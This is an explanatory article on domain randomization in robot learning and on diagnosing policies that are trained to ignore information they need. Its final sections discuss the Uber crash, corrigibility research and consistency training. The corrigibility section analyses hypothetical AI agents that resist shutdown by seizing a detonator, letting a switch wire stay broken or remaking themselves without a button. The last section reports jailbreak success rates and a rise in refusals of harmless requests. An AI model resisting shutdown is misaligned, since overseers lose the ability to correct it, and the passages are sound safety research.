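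Yuan and colleagues trained agents in one fixed setting and tested them in settings that looked different. On five simulated movement tasks, each tested with random colours and separately with video backgrounds, their method, TLDA, had the best average return in seven of the ten cases. With random colours, TLDA scored 371 on a running cheetah task, compared with 294 for the best competing method, but 760 against 837 on a pole-balancing task. In simulated driving under four unfamiliar kinds of weather, TLDA reached the 100-metre mark in only 7.6% to 18% of episodes, and SVEA, which alters the whole image, reached it in 1.2% to 8.8%.

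The tests closest to the red-block example used a robot arm that had to reach a red brick or push it to a white mark. In these tests, SVEA blended each image with an unrelated picture, and TLDA did the same outside its protected areas. DrQ only shifts the image slightly. The figures below are average returns.

| Task and test scene | DrQ | SVEA | TLDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, training colours | 136 | 49 | 124 |
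| Reach, new arm colour | 68 | 21 | 55 |
| Reach, new platform colour | 0.8 | 24 | 89 |
| Reach, both new | 1 | 13 | 36 |
| Push, training colours | 141 | 42 | 109 |
| Push, new arm colour | 88 | 21 | 60 |
| Push, new platform colour | 4 | 34 | 95 |
| Push, both new | 5 | 32 | 56 |

Protecting the sensitive pixels kept most of the return on the training colours and helped greatly on a new platform. Yuan and colleagues also tried protecting random patches in the movement tasks, which hindered training in some cases, so the choice of pixels seems to matter. However, they attribute SVEA's low scores to unstable training, so lost colour information may explain little of the gap. The brick also stayed red, and the robot apparently never had to choose between bricks of different colours.

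### What the sensitivity score can miss

Yuan and colleagues did not test for the following weaknesses, which are inferences from their formulas. The score measures what the current policy reacts to, which may differ from what the task needs. A policy that always uses the medium grip gives the same output whatever happens to the label, so the label's pixels score close to zero and the method can recolour them. This makes it harder for the policy to learn what the label means.

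The policy can still escape this loop because the critic also trains on unaltered images, where the colour predicts the reward if the simulator has kept the real labels. Once the policy starts to use the label, its score rises and the mask may begin to protect it. But if the simulator has assigned the labels at random, even the unaltered images contain no connection between colour and reward, and the label looks irrelevant throughout training.

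Blurring is also a poor test for colour. Blurring the middle of a large, evenly red block leaves it just as red, so even a policy that depends on the colour may hardly react. The edges would score higher, leaving the middle unprotected. And because the threshold is the image's average score, a small label that the policy uses can fall below it if the policy reacts strongly to something else in view, such as the robot's arm.

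Ma and colleagues describe an alternative called EXPAND, in which a person marks the important regions and the program alters only the rest. The person can mark the label before the policy has learned to use it, but they must first know that the label matters.

### Gains and losses in video games

Ko and Ok (2021) measured the benefit and harm of changing colours in *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels, and trained agents on 200 levels of each game with a single background. They tested the agents on the same levels with new backgrounds, and on new levels with the old background. Colour jitter randomly changes properties such as brightness, contrast and saturation. Random convolution changes the colours more drastically by passing the image through a small random network.

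| Colour change | Training levels | New backgrounds | New levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Colour jitter | 0.94–0.98 | 1.37–1.48 | 0.83–0.88 |
| Random convolution | 0.88–0.98 | 1.08–2.11 | 0.70–0.87 |

Scores are relative to an agent trained without augmentation and are averaged over only seven of the 16 games. Each range covers five ways of applying the change.

Backgrounds are a nuisance variable in these games, and ignoring colour helped when they changed. When only the levels changed, every version of augmentation did worse than training without it. The agents may have learned to ignore colours that helped them tell walls, enemies and prizes apart, or the altered images may simply have made learning harder. One version, ExDA, introduces the altered images only after the agent has learned to play. With colour jitter it kept 98% of the training score but only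 88% of the score on new levels, so harder learning can't be the whole explanation.

In the game Heist, where the player must open coloured locks with keys of the same colour, the timing of augmentation mattered a great deal. An agent trained without augmentation scored 9.2 on the training levels. Agents trained with colour changes and random cropping throughout scored 4.9 with one method and 3.5 with another, while adding both only at the end of training gave a score of 9.1. The cropping may have caused part of the drop. The method that adds augmentation at the end also trains the network to keep its old responses to unaltered images, which should preserve any colour cue it has already learned.

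Late colour changes even helped with Heist's backgrounds. An agent that trained on one background and then practised on randomly convolved images scored 8.15 across 15 backgrounds, compared with 6.53 for an agent that trained on all 15 without colour changes. Keys and locks of the same colour probably still match because the change affects the whole image in the same way.

Ko and Ok also deliberately used a bad augmentation, which replaces the image with a black screen. An agent trained only on black screens would learn to ignore the screen. But their methods also kept the original images, and adding the black screens after training lowered the Heist score only to 8.6. In another game, Chaser, using them during training cut the score from 5.6 to 1.5 with one of the methods. Keeping the original images therefore gives some protection against a bad augmentation, but not reliably.

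*Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced a way to choose augmentations by trying them and comparing the returns that follow. Ko and Ok added the option of no augmentation, which their program chose most often in Heist. Such a program can learn to avoid harmful recolouring because using colour still earns reward in the game. It would have no such signal in a simulator that has already randomized the labels.

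### Colour in image recognition

In contrastive learning, a network trains on unlabelled photographs. It learns to give similar internal descriptions to two altered copies of the same photograph and different descriptions to other photographs. If the copies differ in colour, the network learns to ignore colour. Xiao, Wang and colleagues warn in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (2021) that such a network can do poorly on a later task that needs colour, such as telling red cars from yellow ones.

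*Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021) trained the same network with different strengths of colour jitter and found that the stronger the jitter, the less information about an image's colours remained in the network's description of it. *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning* (2022) uses flowers to show that the right choice depends on the property, because ignoring a flower's rotation makes it easier to recognize, while ignoring its colour makes it harder to recognize.

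Yet leaving colour unchanged can also hurt training, because a network can then match two copies of a photograph by colour alone and learn little else. An appendix to *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* reports an experiment on ImageNet-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. Standard training, with colour changes in both copies, reached 81.0% accuracy. When one copy kept its original colours, accuracy fell to 74.9%. The paper's method, which builds several descriptions of each image and keeps colour information in one of them, reached 81.1%, so keeping that information did not make general recognition worse, at least on this test.

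*Feature Dropout* (2022) argues that the benefit of colour augmentation can't come only from teaching a network to ignore colour. Designers who wanted a network to ignore colour completely could convert every image to grey, but they rarely do, because many later tasks, such as identifying birds, need colour. This is a fair objection to the view that every augmentation teaches a network to ignore something. A contrastive network can keep some colour information for a later training stage to use, but a robot policy trained only in a simulator with random labels has no later stage to learn what they mean.

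### What designers randomize now

*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* tests five kinds of randomization separately on a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. The model learned each of five tasks from 100 simulated demonstrations and then controlled a real two-armed robot. The tasks were pressing a bell, placing a cup on a coaster, hitting a block with a hammer, stacking bowls and lifting two bottles. The table gives the unweighted average over the five tasks.

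| What varied in the simulator | Average success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2% |
| Distracting objects | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.9% |
| Background textures | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 20.8% |
| Table height | 26.6% |
| All five | 37.8% |

Randomizing table height by up to 3 centimetres either way helped more than randomizing any other single variable. The task clearly depends on table height, because a robot has to reach lower for a cup on a lower table. Randomizing it probably worked because each demonstration showed the correct movement for its table height and the camera image gave the model evidence of that height.

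None of the five settings recolours the object the robot has to handle, though coloured light tints everything in view. The robot also never has to choose between objects by colour in these tasks. The gains from lighting and backgrounds therefore support varying the surroundings but not recolouring the target.

In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, redrawing the background at every step instead of once per episode raised success on the cup task from 10.2% to 23.1%. Table height and distracting objects stayed fixed within each episode because changing them would have disrupted the task. Redrawing a target's colour at every step would remove even more information than redrawing it once per episode, since the robot could no longer use colour to recognize the same object from one step to the next.

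## Diagnosing the error and choosing a repair

A robot that grips every object the same way may never have received the object's weight as an input, may lack the memory to infer it, or may have trained badly. These faults can produce the same score, but each needs a different repair. An engineer can usually tell them apart with some extra training runs, nearly all in simulation. The procedure here follows from the definitions of a needed variable and the value of information, and is not a published protocol.

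### Three policies with equal budgets

The engineer starts by training a blind, an adaptive and an informed policy on the same task. All three get the same number of simulated steps, the same amount of tuning and several random seeds, the numbers that fix a network's starting weights and the simulator's draws. The test episodes should draw each value of the variable as often as the robot will meet it in use, because an overly wide range exaggerates the loss from not knowing the value. The difference in average return then splits in two:

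$$J_{\text{informed}} - J_{\text{blind}} \;=\; \underbrace{(J_{\text{adaptive}} - J_{\text{blind}})}_{\text{recovered by memory}} \;+\; \underbrace{(J_{\text{informed}} - J_{\text{adaptive}})}_{\text{left for a sensor or label}}$$

The left-hand side estimates the value of information. In the grip example with a test lift, the three policies average 6, 9 and 10, so memory recovers 3 points and a perfect scale could add 1 more. In the simulated comparison behind Rapid Motor Adaptation, memory raised the success rate by 11.1 percentage points, leaving it 2.7 points below that of the policy given the true values.

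No real scale is as accurate as the simulator's true value, so the estimate of how much a sensor could still add is an upper limit. A scale that is right 80% of the time would earn the gripping robot 8 points on its own, but the robot already earns 9 with a test lift, so this scale would add nothing. It is worth training one more policy on readings with realistic errors before buying a sensor.

The blind policy may also receive more information than the engineer intended. Even a single reading of how far a joint lags behind its commanded angle gives some information about the load. To check, the engineer can try to predict the variable from one step's inputs. If the prediction beats chance, the policy is not fully blind, and the comparison probably understates the value of knowing the variable.

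### Ruling out failed training

With perfect training, the informed policy would score at least as well as the adaptive one, and the adaptive one at least as well as the blind one, because a policy can always ignore an extra input. If the measured returns break this order by more than the variation between seeds, at least one policy has trained badly. But the returns can be in the right order even when training went badly.

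*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) reports a clear case of failed training. The experiments used three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. Some policies trained without any variation and others with random mass and friction. A third group trained against five adversaries, networks that learn to disturb the robot's motor commands. The program picked one adversary for each episode. The table gives average returns over ten seeds for policies tested on the same masses and frictions that the randomized policies had trained on.

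| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No variation | 1,182 | 5,659 | 6,336 |
| Random mass and friction | 2,662 | 3,864 | 6,743 |
| Five adversaries | 2,021 | 6,323 | 6,438 |

Randomization gave the best result on Hopper and Ant, as expected when test conditions match training conditions. On HalfCheetah, it scored 32% lower than training without variation.

Missing information can't explain that shortfall. Every policy received the same inputs, namely the current observation and the last action, and none had a memory. The policy that trained against adversaries therefore proves that a network without any reading of mass or friction can average at least 6,323 in these conditions. (Vinitsky and colleagues write that the randomized policy did badly "despite having access to the mass and friction coefficients during training". Their list of inputs contains neither, so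 they presumably mean that it trained on those values.)

The HalfCheetah experiment multiplied the default friction by a factor between 0.1 and 0.9. The randomized policy did poorly except at the slippery end, where it did much better. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect the training objective, because a policy can raise its average by doing worse in some conditions and better in others. They also blame optimization difficulties. Averaging can't be the whole reason, because other policies had a higher average. When they changed the range to between 0.5 and 1.5, the randomized policy became the most robust in the comparison, so the same algorithm could evidently cope with random friction. But the new range excludes the slipperiest floors and also includes the default friction, so it is unclear which change helped.

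An easy check is to run every available policy, including any trained without randomization, across the full test range. If a policy with the same inputs or fewer beats the randomized policy, the randomized policy needs retraining before anyone draws conclusions about missing information.

The training method can matter as much as the range. In *HuMBLE*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) taught humanoid robots to walk like people, given only a velocity command and the robot's own sensors. One policy learned by copying a teacher that also received the full reference motion. Another policy, with the same limited inputs, learned in a single stage without a teacher. On three kinds of motion, the single-stage policy's errors in joint position were 71% larger. For sidestepping, they were 186% larger, and the robot settled into a near-standing posture after a few steps. An engineer who had tried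 only the single-stage method might have concluded that the robot needed another sensor.

Delaying part of the randomization is another way to make learning easier. On the real Unitree G1, a small humanoid, Zhang and colleagues found that the ankles were too stiff and that the robot often stumbled when a foot landed at an unexpected angle. They added bumpy ground to the simulator, but only after the midpoint of the teacher's training, so that the teacher could first learn the human style of walking on a flat floor. Their ablation experiments don't test the delay, so its effect is unknown. Lee advises keeping some earlier cases in training as harder ones are added, and checking that the final mixture still covers the conditions of use.

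A delay can help a policy reach the best behaviour that its inputs allow, but it can't supply a missing input.

### How a good average hides the error

Suppose an episode offers up to 90 points for reaching an object and 10 for gripping it. A blind policy that reaches perfectly and uses the medium grip scores 96 out of 100. Most engineers would be pleased with that total, but the policy earned only 6 of the 10 points for gripping. Lee recommends tracking success, constraint violations and each reward component separately, as well as the total.

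Failures on rare values can also disappear into the average, so the engineer needs the return at each weight as well.

Two policies with the same average performance can also differ in ways that training doesn't reveal. In *Policy Transfer via Kinematic Domain Randomization and Adaptation*, Exarchos, Jiang and colleagues (2020) trained policies for a simulated four-legged robot from several seeds, and all performed almost identically in training. When the policies were moved to simulators that differed from the training one, for example by halving the maximum torque in one leg, some seeds did better than others, and which ones did better depended on the change. A diagnosis based on one seed may therefore reflect chance in that training run.

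### Sweeping the variable

In a sweep, the engineer runs each policy with the variable fixed at one value after another, and plots the return and an action against that value. The action is taken from a comparable moment in each run, such as the grip force when the fingers first close. For comparison, the engineer trains specialists, each on a single value, and tests each one at every value.

The three crates from the earlier example, which need pushes of 10, 20 and 60 newtons, would give the following penalties.

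| Policy | Force used | Crate needing 10 N | Crate needing 20 N | Crate needing 60 N | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist for 10 N | 10 N | 0 | 100 | 2,500 | 867 |
| Specialist for 20 N | 20 N | 100 | 0 | 1,600 | 567 |
| Specialist for 60 N | 60 N | 2,500 | 1,600 | 0 | 1,367 |
| Blind | 30 N | 400 | 100 | 900 | 467 |
| Informed | The right force | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The blind policy's action curve is flat at 30 newtons while the specialists' forces rise from 10 to 60, a pattern typical of the error. A flat curve alone would not prove the error, because a policy should act the same way whatever the value of a true nuisance variable.

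Testing the specialists on each other's crates guards against a false alarm. Two walking robots may develop different gaits only because they started from different seeds, and both may work equally well on every floor. If one specialist matches the best return at every value, a blind policy could copy it without losing any return, however different the specialists look. None of the crate specialists comes close to matching the best return at every value.

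The cross-test can also mislead. A specialist that has only walked on dry floors may fall on a wet one because it never practised there, even though a single careful gait would be best on both. The cross-test would then wrongly suggest that the robot needs to know the friction, when a well-trained blind policy would do nearly as well as a well-trained informed one. Each specialist also uses its whole training budget on one value, so an informed policy may do worse than the specialists only because it has had less practice at each value.

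For an adaptive policy, the engineer should plot an early action and a late one against the randomized variable. The early curve should be flat, since the policy has no evidence yet. If the late curve is also flat, and the specialists' actions differ in a way that affects their returns, the policy has failed to adapt.

Training the specialists takes the most compute. Ten values with five seeds each require 50 more training runs, so it is sensible to begin with the two ends of the range and the middle. A value between these could still need its own action, which three specialists would not reveal.

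### Changing one thing at a time

Changing an object's mass in the simulator also changes how it moves and what every sensor records, so a sweep over masses can't show which of these the policy responds to. A more precise test is to copy the simulator's state and change only the weight reading that the informed policy receives.

If the grip changes, the policy uses the reading. If it doesn't, the engineer should repeat the test at other moments, because weight hardly matters while the hand is still reaching. If the grip never changes, the policy may not have learned to use the reading, or the best action may not depend on weight. The specialists' cross-test helps distinguish these two explanations.

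A policy's response to a reading doesn't prove that the policy needs it, since networks also react to useless inputs. Per-pixel sensitivity scores have the same limitation because they also measure reactions. The engineer can test whether the reaction helps by shuffling the readings between episodes and measuring the return again. With equal shares of light and heavy objects, the informed gripping policy would then choose the wrong grip half the time, and its return would fall from 10 to 5. This drop overstates the value of the information, because a policy trained without the reading would use the medium grip and get more than 5.

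For a visual cue, the equivalent test is to recolour the label and change nothing else. If the policy changes its grip, it is relying on the label. An unchanged grip may mean that the policy trained in a simulator where the labels carried no information, and no experiment in that simulator can show whether real labels do.

The engineer therefore needs some real data, such as photographs and weights of a few hundred objects from the place where the robot will work. The engineer can train a small network to predict weight from these photographs, and a second network to do the same from simulated pictures. If weight is predictable in the real pictures but not in the simulated ones, randomization has probably broken a cue. However, if someone photographed all the heavy objects on the same shelf, the first network may have learned to recognize the shelf rather than anything about the objects.

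### Testing the memory

An adaptive policy may score no better than a blind one because it didn't store evidence about the variable, or because there was none to store. To find out which, the engineer saves the numbers in the policy's memory during many episodes and trains a small separate network, called a probe, to predict the variable from them. The engineer must score the probe on episodes it wasn't trained on. Akkaya and colleagues used such a probe on their Rubik's cube policy.

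Two comparisons make the result easier to interpret. Comparing it with a probe that receives only the current observation shows how much the memory adds. The second comparison is with a larger network that receives the full history and is trained only to predict the variable.

- If the larger network can't predict the variable either, the history probably contains too little evidence. The robot needs a sensor, or a reason to perform an informative action such as a test lift.
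- If the larger network succeeds and the probe fails, the evidence was available, but the policy did not store it in a form the probe could read. Better training may be enough.
- If both succeed, the memory contains the information, but the policy may still not act on it.

For the last case, the engineer replaces the memory with one saved from an episode with a different weight, keeps the current observation the same, and checks whether the grip changes. A mismatched memory can also change the grip for reasons unrelated to weight, so it helps to compare the result with that of swapping in a memory from another episode with the same weight.

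A policy can have all the information it needs even when a probe fails to predict the randomized variable. When a robot pushes a crate at a steady speed, for example, a probe for mass alone may do badly while a probe for mass times friction, which determines the right force, does well. It is often better to train the probe to predict the specialist's action, since that is what the policy has to get right.

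If the robot had to choose its grip in the first second, a probe that works at the end of the episode doesn't show that the robot had the information it needed in time.

### Matching the repair to the cause

| What the tests show | Repair |
|---|---|
| A policy with the same or fewer inputs scores higher on the same range | Retrain, with other settings, a teacher or a gradual schedule |
| The informed policy beats the adaptive one, and the history doesn't reveal the variable in time | Add a sensor or an input |
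| The adaptive policy beats the blind one that is in use | Add memory |
| A feature predicts the variable in real pictures but not in simulated ones | Restore the link in the simulator |
| The policy has to stay blind, and the training mixture differs from the conditions of use | Correct the frequencies |
| The variable has one fixed value on the real machine | Measure it and narrow the range |
| Every remedy costs more than the loss | Keep the blind policy and state the loss |

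Several rows can apply at once, and failed training comes first because it can produce any of the other findings.

The new input need not come from a sensor if the variable stays fixed on the real machine. Exarchos and colleagues scaled the lengths of their simulated robot's leg segments by between 50% and 150% and gave the policy those lengths as inputs. In the target environment, a search program tried a limited number of settings for these inputs and kept the one that earned the most reward. That setting doesn't have to match the robot's true lengths. They tested the method only in simulation. It suits an unknown, fixed property of the robot, but it would be useless for parcels whose weight changes every minute.

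To restore a cue, the simulator should draw the weight first and then draw the colour with the frequencies found in the real pictures for that weight. Making the simulated labels perfect would be a mistake. Suppose that real labels are right 85% of the time and half the objects are heavy. If the simulated labels were always right, the robot would learn to follow them and skip the test lift, because that gives a reward of 10 in training, but it would average only 8.5 in the warehouse. If the simulated labels are also right 85% of the time, the test lift gives a higher average reward than following the label, so the robot learns to test and averages 9 in both places. Lee makes the related point that randomization should respect dependencies between parameters.

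Correcting the frequencies is a weaker repair, because it leaves the policy blind and only changes which compromise it learns.

How far an engineer can narrow a range depends on how much the variable varies in use. A robot's trunk weighs the same every day, so an engineer can weigh it and randomize only over the scale's error. Delay is often measurable too, and Lee advises measuring the delay from sensor to motor on the robot, along with its variation, and reproducing both in simulation. But parcels differ in weight, so weighing one accurately doesn't justify narrowing the range.

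Zhang and colleagues give an example of accepting a loss openly. Their policy normally receives an estimate of the robot's velocity, which can become noisy and drift when the G1 walks outdoors on unstructured ground. They trained another version without that input for such places, and report that it walks stably but follows the commanded speed less precisely. They don't say how much less precisely. An engineer who has run the three-policy comparison could measure the loss, and the robot's users could then decide whether it is acceptable.

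### Fitting the range to real data

Several groups have tried to replace hand-picked ranges with an automatic search. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, search directly for the range that produces the best policy. Their program proposes a mean and a variance for each parameter, trains a policy on values drawn from those distributions, measures the policy's return in the target environment and uses that return to improve the next proposal.

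They tested the method by moving policies from one physics simulator to another, which stood in for the real world. The optimized ranges raised the return on the target by an average of 102% for Hopper and 80% for Walker, a two-legged robot. The smallest gains over five seeds were 28% and 19%. But the starting point was crude, giving every parameter a variance of 1 whatever its units, so the results show that ranges matter a great deal but not how much the method would improve on an experienced engineer's choice. The search also has to train and test a new policy for every set of ranges it proposes, which would be slow and possibly dangerous on a real robot.

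Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki (2022), in *DROPO*, avoid that danger by using only recordings.

1. Someone guides the robot by hand or runs an existing safe policy, and records its states and actions.
2. The program sets the simulator to a recorded state $s_t$ and replays the next $\lambda$ actions, with many different random draws of the physics.
3. It fits a Gaussian distribution, with mean $\bar{s}$ and covariance $\Sigma$, to the states that result.
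4. It adjusts $\phi$, the list of means and variances from which it draws the physics, to make the states that the real robot reached as probable as possible:

$$\max_{\phi}\ \sum_t \log \mathcal{N}\big(s_{t+\lambda};\ \bar{s}^{\,\phi}_{t+\lambda},\ \Sigma^{\phi}_{t+\lambda}\big)$$

5. A policy then trains on the fitted distribution.

Tiboni and colleagues compared DROPO with uniform ranges chosen at random and with DROID, an earlier method that tends to settle on a single value for each parameter. When a real arm had to push a lopsided box to a target, DROPO needed only one recording of about ten seconds to beat both alternatives consistently, and the best pushes ended 2 cm from the target. When another real arm had to hit a hockey puck, DROPO and DROID both beat uniform ranges but did not differ significantly from each other. Tiboni and colleagues suggest that a distribution helps less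 here because the robot hits the puck once and can't correct its mistakes.

The fitted ranges aren't always estimates of the physical quantities they are named after. In a simulated test, Tiboni and colleagues deliberately made Hopper's torso 1 kg too light and did not allow DROPO to change it. DROPO compensated by altering the other three masses. It centred one of them on 4.6 kg, although the true value was 3.9 kg, and gave it a standard deviation of almost 0.6 kg. Policies trained on these ranges did better on average than those from either alternative, so the compensation was useful, but the wide range does not mean that this mass varies.

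A range can also become too narrow. For the real box, DROPO estimated a mass of 1.065 kg with a standard deviation of about 0.13 grams. That is reasonable for one box, but a robot that must push boxes of many weights would be training on only one. Recordings of many boxes would help, though perhaps not enough. In a simulated version of the task, where the box's mass varied between recordings with a standard deviation of 0.3 kg, DROPO estimated a standard deviation of only 0.11 kg. Tiboni and colleagues note that the mass is hard to identify because the box is so much lighter than the robot. They also warn that the method can't estimate the friction of an object that never moves in the recordings, and that the user still has to choose which parameters to include.

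Neither method tests whether the policy should receive the variable as an input. Suppose Vuong and colleagues' search were applied to the grip example, with a blind policy and equal shares of light and heavy objects in the target environment. It could adjust the training mixture until the policy used the medium grip, but it would stop at 6 of 10 points because no mixture does better. If the test site had only light objects, the search would select a training mixture of only light objects and report a score of 10, even though the policy would drop every heavy object.

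More recent work puts more emphasis on knowing when to stop. In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) widen the randomization step by step. They train several critics to give similar outputs for familiar conditions and different ones for new conditions, then measure how much the outputs differ on a small set of recordings from the target environment. Once the difference falls below a threshold, they consider the policy ready for use. If it never does, they advise stopping and reconsidering the randomization or the recordings.

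Agreement among the critics indicates that the target conditions resemble the training conditions, but it doesn't show that the policy has the information it needs. Critics for a blind gripping policy could all correctly predict an average of 6 points for the medium grip, and the method of Danesh and colleagues would approve the policy even though adding a scale could raise that average by 4 points.

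For precise tasks, Lee advises identifying the important dynamics as accurately as is practical, randomizing only over the remaining uncertainty, and testing the policy both at the nominal settings and at settings held out of training. This works well for quantities that stay fixed on the real machine. For a load that changes from job to job, the remaining uncertainty is the full spread of loads, and the engineer has to find out whether the policy can distinguish between loads before deciding how much of that spread to include.

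## Other agents told to ignore something they should track

Designers of other systems also teach or program an agent to ignore something, usually to stop it from overreacting, and sometimes the agent needs what it was made to ignore. This section compares the randomized robot with four such cases: a self-driving car, a theoretical proposal for agents with an off switch, language models that agree too readily with their users, and AI agents that call software tools. Only the researchers in the last case compare their method with domain randomization in robotics. The other links to randomized training are inferences, and some of them fail.

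### A car that discarded an object's past positions

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which drew on the car's log, the software predicted an object's path from its tracking history (its earlier positions) and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it stopped using that object's tracking history. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary.

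| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
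| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and on its path |

The decision to brake depended on how fast she was moving sideways. Estimating that speed takes a few positions in a row, and the software discarded the earlier ones each time it changed her classification. It was therefore similar to a robot policy whose memory someone keeps erasing.

The prediction had faults besides the discarded history. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had kept the same classification for her long enough to use some history, but it still predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and the NTSB found that the design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

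A second rule made the software wait one second before braking once it recognized the emergency, which happened 1.2 seconds before impact. The delay was meant to let the software check the hazard or the human operator take over, but the software did not alert the operator. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms might cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. After that second, the software still did not brake hard, because it was designed to do so only if it could avoid the collision within set limits. Deceleration could not exceed 7 metres per second squared, and could build up by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Full braking therefore took 1.4 seconds to develop, longer than the 1.2 seconds left when the delay began. The four seconds of poor predictions before that probably mattered more than the delay.

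Like a blind policy's compromise, the delay was a single response to two situations, real hazards and false alarms. If false alarms are much more common, waiting may work best on average and still fail in the cases that matter most. But engineers wrote this rule by hand, and no training process weighed the two situations against each other.

The log is strong evidence of what the software did, but weaker evidence of what would have happened under different rules. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, and to brake up to its limit even when braking could only make a collision less severe. Fortune (2019) reported Uber's own estimate that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, but that estimate covers many changes at once. Volvo, which built the car, simulated its factory-fitted emergency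 braking, which was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. In the simulation, which assumed perfect sensors, the system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. The crash is an example of discarding needed information, but that mistake was one of several failures.

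### An agent with no stake in its off switch

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined people who guard against a powerful AI by holding a detonator. The threat gives the AI a reason to seize the detonator, so Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) studied the same idea for a shutdown button. They wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, has no incentive to prevent or cause the press, and builds the same behaviour into any new systems it creates.

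*Human Control* (2023) describes the usual construction. The agent has one utility function for its normal task and another that rewards shutting down when told to, and designers add a carefully tuned compensation so that it neither seeks nor avoids shutdown. Suppose the agent takes an action $a$. Let $q(a)$ be the probability that someone then presses the button, $N(a)$ the expected utility of the task if nobody does, and $S(a)$ the expected utility of shutting down if somebody does. Without compensation, the agent maximizes

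$$(1-q(a))\,N(a) + q(a)\,S(a)$$

and whenever $N(a)$ is larger than $S(a)$, it gains by making a press less likely. Now pay it $N(a) - S(a)$ whenever someone presses the button:

$$(1-q(a))\,N(a) + q(a)\,\big[S(a) + N(a) - S(a)\big] \;=\; N(a)$$

The probability of a press has dropped out, so the agent no longer gains by blocking the button or by pressing it.

The agent also gains nothing by keeping the button working. Suppose a delivery robot earns 100 for its task, and the wire to its shutdown button has frayed. If mending the wire would reduce its earnings to 99, the robot leaves the wire frayed. If the wire is sound and cutting it would reduce its earnings by 1, the robot leaves it alone. Once the agent has no preference about the button, any small gain or loss can decide whether the button keeps working.

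The utility of shutting down, $S(a)$, also drops out. Suppose the robot can carry a load over a crowded walkway and earn 100, or go around and earn 99, and that shutting down makes it drop the load. A normal agent would weigh the chance of hurting someone. The compensated agent takes the walkway, because the compensation cancels everything that happens after a press, including the harm. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call a related goal "effective disbelief", in which an agent behaves as though some event could never happen. They list it as one of three goals that indifference methods can serve, so the designer may want it, but it is a mistake when the agent ought to prepare for the event.

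Arbital's *Utility indifference* adds a requirement that the agent should want to preserve the switch and its effect, even if it can modify itself. It does not supply a method for achieving this, and none of the proposals that Soares and colleagues examined met all their requirements. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) analyses a naive version in which the agent's reward for shutting down equals the reward it would expect once it has reached the state where the button takes effect. Such an agent may still avoid that state or turn itself into an agent without a button. In one example, a slight penalty for avoiding the button is enough to make it accept shutdown, so the outcome again depends on incidental penalties. The paper suggests basing the shutdown reward on what the agent would have received by avoiding shutdown.

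In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) added a safety layer to the agent and proved that the layer works in a model where agents can reason about preserving their own utility functions. The objection about the frayed wire therefore applies to the simple construction, but not necessarily to every design that uses indifference.

The evidence is proofs and small worked examples. They show what an ideal maximizer would do with a given utility function if the model of its world is right, but they can't show how often a trained system would behave this way.

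### Language models that learn to disregard a hint

Language models often change a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one, a behavior known as sycophancy. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to respond to a prompt containing an irrelevant hint as they would without the hint. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model answers the plain prompt and is then trained to give that answer when the hint is added. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead trains the model to bring its internal values on the hinted prompt closer to those on the plain one. Irpan and colleagues call the altered prompts data augmentations, so they make the link with altered images in computer vision themselves.

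Both methods worked on the problem they targeted. Gemma 2 27B went from avoiding a wrong suggestion on 70% of questions to 80% with BCT and 82% with ACT, and its accuracy on plain questions did not fall. Irpan and colleagues also tried the methods on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 67.8% to 2.9%. However, it also reduced the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered, from 98% to 73% on one test and from 90% to 78% on another. The researchers attribute part of this drop to how they selected the training settings, and expect that mixing in examples of harmless requests would help.

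They also warn that models trained this way might learn to ignore too much. Their sycophancy test could not detect this because the user's suggestion was always wrong, so a model that ignored every suggestion would get a perfect score.

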